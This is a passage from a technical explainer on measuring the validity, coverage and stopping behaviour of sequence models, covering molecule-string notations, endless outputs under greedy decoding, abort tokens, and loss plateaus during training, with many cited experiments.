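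Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, report an extreme case with Qwen3-8B, an openly released model far larger than the others discussed here. They asked for strings of 16 balanced brackets nested at most three deep. Without a mask, the model had about a one in ten million chance of producing a valid string. With the mask, its output always followed the grammar, so a 100% validity rate under constrained decoding is a test of the mask rather than the model.

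Masking also changes how often each valid output appears. Suppose a model chooses between two legal first tokens, A and B, with equal probability. It finishes correctly 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B. If the user samples without a mask and discards the invalid outputs, 90% of the remaining outputs begin with A. With a mask, only half do, because the mask removes illegal next tokens without adjusting for how likely the model is to finish correctly after each legal one.

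Nie and colleagues measured the gap between these two distributions by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance was 0.996 for Qwen3-8B on the bracket task. The distributions agree only when every legal token gives the same chance of a valid finish. Correcting the mask requires knowing that chance for each token, and Nie and colleagues show that an efficient way to calculate it exactly is unlikely to exist for grammars in general. Sampling outputs and discarding the invalid ones gives the right distribution without this calculation, but it is impractical when only one sample in ten million is valid.

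A notation can prevent invalid outputs, as a mask does. SELFIES is an alternative to SMILES in which every sequence of symbols decodes to a possible molecule. Its decoder tracks how many more bonds each atom can form and reinterprets any symbol that would exceed the limit. A model can still produce output that isn't a proper SELFIES sequence. *BioMatrix* (2026), which trained models of up to at least 4 billion parameters on both notations, reports validity of 99.5% to 99.9% with SELFIES and 95.1% to 99.4% with SMILES.

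Repairing outputs after generation has a similar effect on the validity score. *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?* (2025) reads an invalid SMILES string with an error-tolerant parser, then converts the result to SELFIES and back, so the final string is always valid. Schoenmaker and colleagues instead trained a transformer to correct invalid strings. It fixed between 35% and 80% of them, depending on the generator, but also altered 14% of strings that were already valid. Only the validity rate before masking or repair is evidence of what the model itself has learned.

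### Whether invalid strings are a fault

A molecule generator can produce only valid molecules and still cover little of the data, like the model that only writes "a b end", but this failure is harder to see with molecules. Researchers often look for it with the Fréchet ChemNet distance (FCD). They run generated and real molecules through a neural network trained on biological activity, then compare the averages and spread of the network's internal values for the two sets. A lower distance means a closer match.

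Skinnider used FCD to compare SMILES and SELFIES. He trained 90 models on each notation, varying the size and diversity of the training set, and drew 500,000 strings from each model. In the main experiment, 100% of the strings from the SELFIES models were valid, compared with an average of 90.2% for the SMILES models. Yet the valid molecules from the SMILES models matched the data better. The advantage of SMILES was larger where the SMILES models produced more invalid strings.

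His explanation is that invalid strings are mostly poor samples. All the main types of invalid string had higher losses than valid ones, so discarding them removes outputs the model gave a low probability. A SELFIES decoder turns the same kind of poor sample into a valid molecule, so it stays in the set.

To test this, Skinnider kept the trained SELFIES models and changed only the decoder. He first allowed carbon atoms five bonds instead of four, then removed the bond limits, and discarded whatever RDKit rejected. Both times, the generated molecules matched the data more closely. With the limits in place, the strings that needed them to become valid had distorted the whole set, because they had too few aromatic rings, such as benzene, and too many non-aromatic ones.

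Since the models were the same before and after, this is good evidence that discarding invalid outputs works better than forcing them to be valid. Discarding removes the part of the excess loss due to invalid strings, which is only 0.10 nats per molecule at the 90.2% validity of plain sampling. It leaves the mismatch among valid molecules, which forced validity can make worse. Discarding also takes little compute, since RDKit can check a million strings in 7.5 minutes on one processor.

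A harder training set could plausibly increase both the number of invalid SMILES strings and the gap between the two notations, so the correlation between them doesn't show that a model improves by making more errors. Invalid strings also can't account for all of the SMILES advantage, because some of it remained after Skinnider removed the bond limits.

A year earlier, Schoenmaker and colleagues had objected to discarding invalid strings because errors are probably more common in long and complex strings, so discarding them may tilt the sample towards simple molecules. *ChemFixer* (2025) cites Skinnider's finding that SELFIES biases the molecules a model learns to produce, but still repairs invalid SMILES strings to recover molecules that would otherwise be lost. Skinnider's decoder test compares discarding with the SELFIES rules, so it doesn't show whether a better repair method could beat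 both.

*BioMatrix* supports part of his case with newer and larger models. SELFIES outputs were valid more often, but when asked to generate a molecule containing a specified chemical group, the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded 27% of the time with SMILES and 0.5% with SELFIES.

Within a single notation, validity and FCD usually improve together, as some of Moku and Ju's results show:

| Model | Parameters | Valid | FCD |
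|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 111,000 | 62.1% | 4.58 |
| Repeated block | 15,000 | 81.2% | 4.57 |
| GPT | 527,000 | 87.6% | 3.01 |
| Repeated block | 31,000 | 91.7% | 3.10 |
| Repeated block | 53,000 | 95.3% | 2.76 |
| GPT | 813,000 | 98.7% | 2.44 |

The 53,000-parameter repeated-block model has higher validity and a better FCD than the 527,000-parameter GPT. Moku and Ju describe their repeated-block models as slightly worse on FCD. For those with at least 53,000 parameters, this is true only in comparison with GPTs of at least 813,000 parameters, which also have higher validity. In some other comparisons, the model with higher validity does not have a better FCD. The 15,000-parameter model's validity is 19 points higher than the smallest GPT's, but its FCD is no better. The 31,000-parameter model has higher validity than the 527,000-parameter GPT but a slightly worse FCD. In the distillation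 experiment, validity fell from 98.1% to 89.3%, while FCD changed only from 2.23 to 2.21.

Small differences in FCD should be interpreted cautiously because the score depends on the number of generated molecules as well as their quality. Özcelik and Grisoni found that the score kept falling until they had more than 10,000 molecules, and in some comparisons more than a million. Moku and Ju drew 1,000 strings per model, which is below that range.

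### Counting coverage against a complete list

FCD compares summaries of two sets and doesn't measure how many valid molecules a model is unable to generate. Measuring that requires a full list of valid molecules. The GDB-13 database comes close to one, with about 976 million molecules. A program generated them by working through the possible structures with up to 13 atoms, not counting hydrogen, and removing those that broke its chemical rules.

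Arús-Pous, Blaschke and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the GDB-13 chemical space using deep generative models*, trained a recurrent network on a random million of these, about 0.1% of the total. They then drew 2 billion strings and counted how many different GDB-13 molecules appeared. Even a perfect model would miss some by chance. If it gives each of N molecules the same probability, k draws are expected to cover the following share:

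$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^k$$

With N at 976 million and k at 2 billion, the ceiling is 87.1%. The network's coverage started at about 54% and peaked at 69.2% after 90 passes through the training data. Its validity rate was above 96.5% from the first pass onwards, so tracking that rate alone would have missed almost all of this improvement.

Loss was more informative. The training molecules are a uniform sample from a list of known size N, so the lowest average loss a model can reach over the whole list is ln N, or 20.7 nats per molecule, and a perfect model would give every molecule exactly this loss. Arús-Pous and colleagues found that the average and spread of the loss on held-out molecules both levelled off in roughly the period when coverage was highest. They used the loss distributions to choose a stopping point and confirmed the choice by counting.

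The network missed some kinds of molecule more often than others. Arús-Pous and colleagues trained 25 networks on different samples and drew 2 billion strings from each. Molecules with four or more rings appeared much less often than others, and 5.7 million molecules never appeared. Each ring in SMILES needs a matching pair of digits in the right places, and the digits for a fourth or later ring are rare in the data. Having many rings therefore makes a string easier to get wrong and the molecule less likely to appear in the output.

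A follow-up by Arús-Pous, Johansson and colleagues (2019), *Randomized SMILES strings improve the quality of molecular generative models*, separates coverage into three measures. Completeness is the share of the list that the model produces, divided by the share a perfect model would produce. Uniformity measures how evenly the model samples the molecules it produces, and closedness is the share of all its outputs that belong to the list. The best model trained on one fixed spelling per molecule was 99.4% valid according to RDKit, but its closedness was only 86.1%, so about 13% of its outputs were molecules that RDKit accepted but GDB-13 did not contain. In the earlier experiment, most molecules of this kind broke one of the database's stricter rules, though some were missing because the list has gaps.

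That model covered 72.8% of GDB-13. Another, trained on randomly chosen spellings, produced slightly fewer valid outputs (98.7%) but covered 77.0%. The best model scored high on both measures, with 99.9% validity and 83.0% coverage. It was trained on a more restricted set of spellings, chosen at random again for each pass through the data.

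## Measuring whether the model stops where it should

A checker rejects both `a a a b b end`, which is one b short, and a random jumble of letters. Counting stopping errors separately helps distinguish a model that writes the right content but stops in the wrong place from one that never learned the content.

### Four stopping failures

| Failure | Example | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Ends too early | a a a b b end | End tokens before the correct stopping point |
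| Ends too late | a a b b b end | End tokens after the correct stopping point |
| Never ends | a a a a a … | Outputs with no end token, however high the length limit |
| Ends where the rules forbid it | [ end | End tokens at points where the rules don't allow an ending |

An evaluator can count early and late endings only when each output has one correct stopping point, as in the a-and-b strings. In a bracket language, `( ) [ end` stops one token after one legal ending and one token before another, so it could be called either late or early. The evaluator can only check whether the rules allow an ending there. A taxi route that stops at the wrong intersection also belongs in the last row.

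Early and late endings cancel out in an average length. If half of a model's strings stop one b early and the other half stop one b late, the average length is right but none of the strings is valid. Both errors occur in practice. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on image captioning, cites earlier work on translation models that stop too soon and on captioning models that keep writing after describing everything in the picture.

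An evaluator can find some of these errors without generating any text, by giving the model correct prefixes. The evaluator adds up the probability the model assigns to the end token wherever the rules forbid an ending, and to all other tokens wherever the rules require one. This test can't detect outputs that never end, because every held-out string does end, so detecting them requires free-running generation.

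### What a length limit hides

Every evaluation has to cut generation off at some point. If the evaluator records only output length, an output that would never have ended looks the same as one that is just long.

*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) gives an example with much larger models. It counts how many earlier tokens a model draws on while it writes, with and without a new method. For Gemma-4-12B, the count with the method was 183% of the ordinary model's. About 6% of the responses reached the 8,000-token limit without ending, and excluding such responses from both counts lowered the figure to 98%.

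Repeating the test with a higher token limit distinguishes outputs that end late from those that never end. Under plain sampling, a limit of 20 tokens cuts off 4% of the strings from a perfect a-and-b model, and a limit of 100 cuts off about one in 39 million. Under greedy decoding, both limits cut off every string. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) used limits of 1,500, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Its two largest models looped about as often at 8,000 tokens as at 4,000, so doubling the limit didn't help them finish.

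Searching for repeated text is a poor substitute for this test. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes converting a 27-billion-parameter model to write single bytes. In one greedy-decoding test during the pilot stage, 34 of 198 answers filled the length limit. In a different test, 42% of answers from the first converted 27-billion-parameter model did. About half of the runaway outputs repeated the same characters endlessly. The others kept reconsidering the problem with almost no repetition, which the paper attributes to training passages that never ended with an end symbol counted in the loss. Outputs that repeat themselves can also still end. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, penalizing repeated tokens raised the number of outputs with tight loops on one prompt from two of eight to seven of eight, yet more outputs ended on their own.

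### How little stopping adds to the loss

An output of any length contains one end token. If a model's loss on that token is 1 nat too high, the average loss over a 100-token output rises by only 0.01 nats, and perplexity rises by 1%.

Two models with that same small increase in loss can behave very differently. Suppose a task's correct outputs are all 100 tokens long, with one legal token at each position. Model A is perfect until the last position, where it gives the end token a probability of 0.37 and some other token 0.63. Model B is perfect at the last position but gives the end token a probability of 0.01 at each of the 99 positions before it. Both have an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token, and under plain sampling both stop correctly 37% of the time. When model A fails, its output runs too long or never ends, while model B's failures all end too early. With greedy decoding, model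 A never stops at the right point and model B always does.

### A perfect model that never stops

A model with zero excess loss can still fail to stop. With greedy decoding, the perfect a-and-b model writes a forever, because the most probable next token is always another a, with probability 0.7. More training can't help, because the model's probabilities are already correct.

Sampling from the same model ends with probability 1. The string has to end once a b appears, and the chance that the first k letters are all a is 0.7^(k−1), which shrinks towards zero as k grows. The endless string that greedy decoding produces therefore has probability zero under the model.

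As the temperature falls, the model's output shifts gradually from one behaviour to the other. The average number of a's is 3.3 at temperature 1, 6.4 at 0.5, 70 at 0.2 and about 4,800 at 0.1. All of these strings eventually end and are valid, but a limit of 1,000 tokens would cut off 90% of those generated at temperature 0.1.

If the probability of switching to b were above 0.5 instead, greedy decoding would always write `a b end`. It can't produce any other string from this language, because it makes the same choice after every a.

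### Endless outputs from trained models

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues formalized the problem in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020). They call a model consistent if it gives endless outputs a total probability of zero. A decoding method is consistent with respect to such a model if it also has zero probability of producing an endless output.

Most ordinary networks are consistent. If a network's internal values are bounded, it always gives the end token at least some fixed probability ξ, so the chance that sampling continues for t tokens is at most (1 − ξ)^t, which falls to zero as t grows. This guarantee does not hold for greedy decoding and top-k sampling because they consider only some of the tokens at each step, and these may not include the end token. The main theorem is that there is a consistent model that produces an endless output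 every time under a decoding method of this kind. The proof constructs a network that always ranks the end token last.

The theorem shows only that such a model exists, so Welleck and colleagues also tested trained ones. They gave each model the first ten tokens of a passage from Wikipedia and measured the non-termination ratio, the share of continuations that reached a limit of L tokens. For two kinds of recurrent network, a simple one and an LSTM, which has a better memory, L was 1,500, more than ten times the longest training sequence. The transformer GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, had a limit of 500. They also built a self-terminating version of each model:

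| Model, greedy decoding | Reached the limit | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 12.4% | 186.4 |
| Self-terminating version | 0% | 191.6 |
| LSTM | 1.5% | 178.2 |
| Self-terminating version | 0% | 186.0 |
| GPT-2 | 37.9% | 20.9 |
| Self-terminating version | 0% | 27.3 |

The two ordinary recurrent networks differ by only 0.045 nats per token in loss, but the simple one reached the limit eight times as often. Under plain sampling, neither reached it. GPT-2's 37.9% isn't comparable with the other figures because its limit was lower, at 500 tokens, and some of its continuations might have ended after that.

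### Building the ending into the model

In a self-terminating model, each token multiplies the probability of continuing by at most 1 − ε, so the probability of ending can only rise. With ε at 0.001, the setting for the recurrent networks in the table, the end token's probability passes one half within about 693 tokens, and greedy decoding must then select it. With ε at 0.0001, this can take ten times as long, and a few outputs ran past the 1,500-token limit.

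The guarantee raises the loss by 0.03 to 0.04 nats per token for the recurrent networks and by 0.26 for GPT-2. It also ensures only that an output ends, and the ending may come in the wrong place. Under greedy decoding, a self-terminating model of the a-and-b language would still write a's until the end token became the most probable choice. Its non-termination ratio would be 0%, but its validity rate would also be 0% because every output would contain only a's.

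Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*, attributed the increase in perplexity to the rule that the probability of ending can never fall. Suppose the training data contain "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl". The probability of ending should be high after "boy", but it should drop sharply if a comma follows. Their version sets only a minimum, 1 − (1 − ε)^t after t tokens, and lets the probability rise and fall freely above it. The minimum approaches 1, so every output still ends eventually.

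With ε at 0.00001, this version of GPT-2 had a perplexity of 20.69, compared with 20.72 for the ordinary model and 21.16 for the best self-terminating one. At that setting, the guarantee has little practical effect because the minimum doesn't reach one half until about 69,000 tokens, and GPT-2 can handle only 1,024. With greedy decoding and a limit of 1,000 tokens, 23% of its continuations reached the limit, compared with 27% for the ordinary model, a smaller difference than the variation between training runs. Raising ε to 0.0005 cut the share that reached the limit to 7% but increased perplexity to 21.63.

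Choi and colleagues warn that a limit of 1,000 tokens is too low to settle whether a model is consistent, and one of their results shows why. Under top-p sampling with p = 0.2, 73% of the self-terminating model's continuations reached the limit, compared with 25% of the ordinary model's. Only the self-terminating model is guaranteed to end, so its outputs were finite but very long. The simplest remedy was to change the decoding method. With top-k sampling at k = 2, the measured share of the ordinary GPT-2's continuations that reached the limit was zero.

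### End tokens and longer outputs

A model can also stop too early because it has learned how long outputs usually are. Newman and colleagues tested this in 2020 by training some networks with end tokens and others without, then evaluating both on outputs longer than any in training.

One task was SCAN, a set of artificial commands such as "walk left twice", each with one correct list of actions. The networks trained on lists up to a certain length and were then tested on longer ones, up to 48 actions. To score content separately from stopping, the evaluators blocked the end token and cut each output off at the correct length. The table gives the share of outputs that were exactly right, as the median of five runs:

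| Network and longest training output | With end tokens, stops on its own | With end tokens, cut at correct length | Without end tokens, cut at correct length |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 22 | 16% | 18% | 61% |
| LSTM, 40 | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| Transformer, 22 | 0% | 53% | 58% |
| Transformer, 40 | 0% | 97% | 100% |

When trained on outputs of up to 40 actions, the transformer scored 0% when it had to choose where to stop and 97% when the stopping point was chosen for it, so almost all of its failures came from stopping in the wrong place. For the LSTM trained on outputs of up to 22 actions, cutting outputs at the correct length barely helped, but training without end tokens more than tripled its score. Learning to predict the end had therefore also damaged the content of its outputs.

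The results on brackets were similar. Newman and colleagues trained LSTMs on strings of two kinds of bracket with limited nesting, then tested them on strings about ten times as long. The score was the proportion of closing brackets for which the model gave the correct kind more than 80% of the probability it gave to both kinds. Networks trained with end tokens scored 0.60 to 0.68, while those trained without them scored 0.86 to 0.98. The internal values of the networks with end tokens varied more with position in the string and became disorganised beyond the lengths seen in training. In German-to-English translation, leaving out end tokens made no consistent difference, possibly because ordinary sentences contain other clues to their length.

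A model trained without end tokens can't stop by itself, but it may still contain information about where a string can end. Newman and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict these points from the bracket networks' internal values. On the long strings, the classifier was right 92% to 100% of the time for networks trained without end tokens, and 90% to 97% for those trained with them.

### Loops caused by learning errors

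Recent work on endless outputs focuses on reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) reproduced these models' loops in a transformer with about 85 million parameters, trained from scratch on a task with exact rules. The loops they studied came from models that had finished training, but small models may also repeat themselves during training while their loss is on a plateau.

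Each input describes a graph in which a start point leads to a junction with five branches, and names the end of one branch as the goal. At each step, the walks in the training data move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. A perfect model would reach the goal under greedy decoding, because the step towards the goal is always the most probable.

Learning to identify the branch that leads to the goal is hard. A model that can't tell the five branches apart splits the 0.7 probability equally among them, giving each 0.14, so jumping back, at 0.3, becomes the most probable move. Greedy decoding then moves back and forth between the start and the junction. The trained model reached the goal in 5.5% of tests, while picking a branch at random would succeed in 20%. This mistake does raise the loss, by 0.7 × ln 5, or 1.13 nats, each time the model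 has to choose without knowing the correct branch.

A much smaller error can also cause loops. In another version of the task, the training walks pick a branch at random, follow it to the end and start again if the goal isn't there. Each branch should have a probability of 0.2, and the trained model was off by around 0.05. Giving one branch 0.25 and another 0.15 raises the loss by only 0.013 nats per choice. But the same branches tended to have slightly higher probabilities on each visit, so greedy decoding kept returning to them. Greedy decoding reached the goal in 44% of tests, compared with about 99% for sampling. When Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks to favour branches not yet visited, greedy decoding succeeded every time.

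An endless greedy output can therefore come from a learning error or from correct probabilities. With greedy decoding, a perfect model would loop on a-and-b strings but finish on the walks that jump back to the start, so a loop on those walks is evidence that the model has learned something wrong. An evaluator needs to work out what greedy decoding would do with the true probabilities before treating a loop as a fault in the model.

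Sampling at a higher temperature breaks the loops but doesn't correct the errors. In a version of the first task where the training walks sometimes explored wrong branches, outputs at temperature 1 averaged 67 tokens, compared with 25 for a perfect model. Many outputs that would have looped at a lower temperature ended late instead.

Pipis and colleagues found the same tendency in openly released models answering competition mathematics questions. They counted an answer as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its answers and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family in 37%. Developers have begun to train models against looping. *Jais 3* (2026) describes a short extra training stage that uses a model's own loops, for six models with 0.9 billion parameters or more.

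### Training a model to abort

An end token marks an output as finished, even when the model has made a mistake it can't undo. Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, gave small transformers an abort token, which stops an attempt and marks it as failed.

The models had one layer and either 0.2 million or 1.9 million parameters. They had to find a path between two named points in a network of 100 to 500 points joined by one-way links. The input didn't list the links, so the models had to learn them from example paths. Half of the training examples were correct paths. The rest began with a correct partial path, continued with one step along a link that didn't exist, and finished with the abort token. The loss on these examples counted only the abort token, so the models learned to flag a bad step without learning to make one.

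Feng and colleagues put each output into one of five classes. An output is valid if it follows existing links from the start to the target. The other classes, in the order the evaluation program checks them, are:

- abort, for any output that contains the abort token;
- syntax, for outputs with too few points;
- wrong end, for paths that start or finish at the wrong point;
- non-edge, for paths with the right endpoints and at least one link that doesn't exist.

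Because of this order, a path that uses a missing link and finishes in the wrong place counts only as a wrong end. No class covers outputs that reach the length limit. The links never lead back to an earlier point, so an endless output must break a rule, but the classes don't distinguish it from a path that stopped in the wrong place.

An abort is justified if no continuation could have turned the partial path into a valid output. A program can check this exactly. For the larger model, 94% to 99% of aborts were justified, depending on the size of the network. For the smaller models, the range was 68% to 94%, so in the worst case almost a third of aborts were on paths that still had a valid completion.

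The larger model's aborts depend on the rule. After a step along a missing link, when the target was still within reach, it gave the abort token an average probability of 0.987. When Feng and colleagues replaced only the previous point, so that the same last step became legal, the probability fell to 0.001.

Abort training can lower the ordinary validity rate, since an abort counts as invalid. In networks of 500 points, the smaller models lost about 11 percentage points and the larger one less than 3. Abort training helps when a program discards aborted attempts and tries again. The program also discards paths that don't end at the target, including those from models without abort training. With up to 100 attempts allowed, the larger model returned a valid path 98.9% to 99.7% of the time with abort training, compared with 95.0% to 98.3% without it. The abort-trained version needed at most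 1.09 attempts on average.

Learning to flag illegal steps didn't teach the models where to stop. In a maze task, the program accepted every output that didn't abort. Retrying cut the share of returned paths that crossed a wall from 22.5% to 13.7%, but the share that ended in the wrong place stayed between 20% and 23%.

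## Reading loss and rule errors during one training run

Researchers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals during training. They can then plot validation loss and rule-following at each checkpoint. The two often improve together, but sometimes the loss falls for thousands of steps while the model breaks the rule as often as before. In other runs, both stay flat and then improve suddenly, or the model makes fewer errors while its validation loss rises.

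### Loss falls while rule errors stay the same

Mahajne and Moldwin's number task has twelve tokens: the numbers 0 to 10 and a plus sign. The generator writes a plus with probability 0.3 and otherwise picks a number at random. After a plus, it must repeat the most recent even number. In the sequence 5 3 8 7 + 8 10 2 4 + 4, an 8 follows the first plus and a 4 follows the second.

The transformer had one layer and one attention head, and it processed at most eight tokens at a time. It represented each token and each position with two numbers, so every internal step could be plotted in two dimensions. The training set had 2,000 sequences of 20 to 50 tokens.

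The loss fell steeply for about 2,000 steps and then more slowly. The rule error stayed near 90%, about what random guessing gives, for about the first 7,500 of the 20,000 steps, even though the loss was falling. It then dropped, eventually to almost zero.

Mahajne and Moldwin propose that the model first learned how often each token occurs and how to tell the plus from the numbers, and then learned the rule. Their checkpoints fit this order. The plus moved away from the numbers in the model's two-dimensional map within the first few thousand steps, and the even and odd numbers separated clearly between steps 5,000 and 10,000. To follow the rule, the model must also attend to the right earlier token. In the finished model, a plus attends mainly to even numbers, and most strongly to the latest one.

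An idealised calculation shows how much the loss can fall before the model follows the rule. A plus almost never follows another plus, so about 23% of tokens are plus signs and another 23% are the numbers the rule determines. The table gives the loss for a model that has learned each of these things perfectly and nothing further:

| What the model has learned | Loss, all positions | Loss after a plus | Rule error |
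|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (uniform guessing) | 2.48 | 2.48 | 92% |
| How often each token occurs | 2.36 | 2.44 | 100% |
| That an even number follows a plus | 2.17 | 1.79 | 83% |
| Which even number follows | 1.76 | 0 | 0% |

The last row is the loss floor, 0.72 nats below uniform guessing. By the third row, the loss has fallen by 0.31 nats, so about 43% of the possible improvement comes before the model can pick the right even number. The rule error rises at one point because the plus is the most common token overall but is always wrong after another plus.

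These figures ignore the eight-token window. If training cuts the sequences into blocks of eight, the most recent even number lies outside the block for about 18% of plus signs. The lowest reachable loss is then about 1.84 nats, and the 43% becomes 48%.

A loss curve that levels off near 2.17 nats could look like the end of training if it isn't compared with the floor. Separately plotting the loss after a plus sign makes the problem easier to see, because that loss is still 1.79 nats when it should be zero.

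The rule error is also slow to respond because it depends only on which token ranks first. Suppose the model gives the correct even number a probability of 0.30 and an earlier even number 0.35. Its loss is 1.20 nats, well below the 1.79 for guessing evenly among the six even numbers, but the prediction still counts as an error. If the correct number then rises to 0.50, the error disappears, although half the probability is still on forbidden tokens. Invalid mass would fall gradually, from 0.83 when guessing to 0.70 and then 0.50.

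Mahajne and Moldwin trained only one model from one random starting point, so the 7,500-step figure could vary between runs. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained 100 one-layer transformers on an artificial grammar and found evidence that the general order is common.

Each string in the grammar contains one token from each of four groups, M, N, P and Q, in that order, with a filler token at the beginning or end. Each group has 40 tokens, and there are ten fillers. P and Q each divide into four sets of ten, and after a token from one P set, only tokens from the matching Q set are legal.

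The models learned the four broad groups first, then the division of those groups into halves, and finally the sets of ten. In a separate run of 150,000 steps, the model's internal representations separated P from Q by step 24,000, the halves by step 69,000 and the sets of ten by step 134,000. Wang and colleagues found the same order when they rearranged the groups in six ways and trained ten models on each arrangement.

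At 15,000 steps, one model ranked all 40 Q tokens above every other token when a Q token was due. Within those 40, the 10 legal tokens were mixed in with the 30 forbidden ones, and some tokens that had never followed such a beginning in training ranked above some that had.

The paper has no loss curves, but the loss at each stage can be estimated from the grammar. At the Q position, guessing uniformly among all 170 tokens gives a loss of 5.14 nats. Guessing among the 40 Q tokens gives 3.69, and guessing among the ten legal ones gives 2.30. A model that has learned only the broad groups has therefore made just over half of the possible improvement at that position, while still giving three quarters of its probability to forbidden tokens.

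### Loss and errors stay flat, then improve together

On some tasks, a model gets very little credit for a partly correct method. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) studies one such task, in which the input is 16 numbers between 1 and 16. The first output copies the first input. Each later output is the sum of the input at that position and the one before it, minus 17 if the sum is 17 or more. For inputs beginning 5, 9, 14, the outputs begin 5, 14, 6.

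A transformer with one layer and one attention head was trained on 256 new examples at every step. The loss soon became almost flat for about a hundred steps, then fell rapidly to its lowest value, and accuracy rose just as suddenly.

During the plateau, the model got the first output right and mostly failed on the other 15. If it had learned only to copy and guessed the sums, about 12% of its outputs would be correct, and its loss over the whole sequence would be 2.63 nats per token, compared with 2.89 for uniform guessing. The lowest achievable loss is 1.30 because the model also has to predict the random inputs.

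The loss stays flat partly because using only one of the two inputs barely helps the model. It rules out one of the 17 possible answers, which lowers the loss on that output by 0.06 nats. Using both inputs lowers it by 2.83 nats, but only if the model has also learned to add them. In the plus task, by contrast, the loss falls as soon as the model learns that an even number comes next.

#### Changes during the plateau

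Gopalani and Hu looked for progress that the loss did not show. One of their measures, repetition frequency, is the share of neighbouring outputs that are identical. It would be about 6% in correct answers. The model's repetition frequency was low at the start of training, then rose to about 80% within the first 50 steps because the model was writing the same number over and over.

Their second measure, attention progress, is the share of total attention that goes to the inputs each output depends on:

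$$\text{APM}=\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}|A_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)}|A_{ij}|}$$

$A_{ij}$ is the attention from position i to position j, and Ω is the set of pairs the task requires. For the third output, for example, only the second and third inputs count. Attention progress rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over the run. Between steps 50 and 150, it increased noticeably and repetition decreased, while the loss barely moved.

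Early in training, the internal values for different output positions also became almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. It is therefore unsurprising that the model kept writing the same number. The similarity also began to fall before the loss did.

Gopalani and Hu tested whether attention was slowing the model's learning by altering it during training. Multiplying the attention to the correct inputs by ten from the start sped up learning and reduced repetition, while multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened the plateau. They then trained new models with some components fixed at their values from a fully trained model. When the attention and embedding weights were fixed this way, the rest of the network learned quickly, with no significant plateau. Fixing the feed-forward layer or embeddings without the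 attention weights did not remove the plateau.

These experiments are good evidence that slow learning of attention causes the delay in this model. Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention is slow to learn. They found similar behaviour with other kinds of attention, more layers and a different training algorithm, and on other tasks. In multi-digit addition, for instance, the partial solution was the leading digit of the sum, which is always 0 or 1.

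Attention progress is useful only when the evaluator knows which earlier tokens each output depends on. Repetition can be measured from the outputs alone, but it can take different forms. In a task where the correct outputs were running totals, the model rarely output the same number twice in a row, but it still used only a few different numbers. Measuring how evenly the model used the tokens revealed the repetition that counting identical neighbours missed.

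Repetition also isn't proof that a model is about to improve. When Gopalani and Hu trained a model to output the first input 16 times, its loss fell without a noticeable plateau. They suggest that models repeat themselves early in training because repetitive sequences are easy to learn. A fall in repetition while the loss is still flat is a more informative sign.

#### Sudden jumps in validity

A validity rate can jump even when the model improves steadily, because small errors add up over a complete output. With 15 sums in each answer, a model that gets 50% of them right completes about one answer in 33,000 if its errors are independent. At 90% per sum it completes 21% of answers, and at 99% it completes 86%. An evaluator who tracks only complete answers would see almost no progress for most of the run and then a rapid rise. In Gopalani and Hu's experiment, the loss itself dropped suddenly,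 so the scoring can't fully explain the jump there.

### Behaviour improves after validation loss stops falling

The best-known example of late improvement is grokking. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small networks on part of a table of arithmetic results and tested them on the rest. The networks fitted the training examples early but began to answer the held-out examples correctly only much later, after further training on the same data.

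Gopalani and Hu point out that grokking requires a fixed training set that the network can memorise. Their model saw new examples at every step, so its plateau had a different cause.

*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reported a related effect in language-like tasks, called structural grokking. After accuracy on ordinary held-out data levelled off, the models needed much more training before they began to handle new sentences that required the correct nested structure.

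These results are a reason to be careful with early stopping, which ends training when the validation score stops improving. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, found that early stopping had made transformers look worse than they were at combining familiar parts in new ways. Accuracy on the new combinations could keep rising long after the usual validation score had stopped improving.

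### Two examples from larger models

In recent experiments, validation loss rose while performance improved, but the models were much larger than most of those discussed so far. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter next-token model on 1.5 billion tokens of text for 64 epochs, or full passes through the data, in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*.

The multiple-choice test compared the model's loss on each possible answer. As training continued, the losses on both correct and incorrect answers rose, but those on incorrect answers rose faster, so the gap kept widening.

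Multiple-choice accuracy depends on the gap between the loss on the correct answer and the loss on incorrect ones. Suppose the loss on the correct answer rises from 3.0 to 3.5 nats and the loss on an incorrect one rises from 3.4 to 4.5. Both answers become less likely, but the correct one goes from 1.5 to 2.7 times as likely as the incorrect one.

Choosing among a few supplied answers is easier than writing a valid output from scratch. In a closer comparison, Ni and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write Python code, running for about 150 epochs. The validation loss of the next-token version began to rise early, but its scores on programming problems usually got worse only later, so the rise in loss was a poor guide to when performance would decline.

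*Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Palmeira Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The model reads a description of a room, writes an action such as opening a cabinet, and reads the result. The simulation serves as a checker because it determines whether the model has completed the task.

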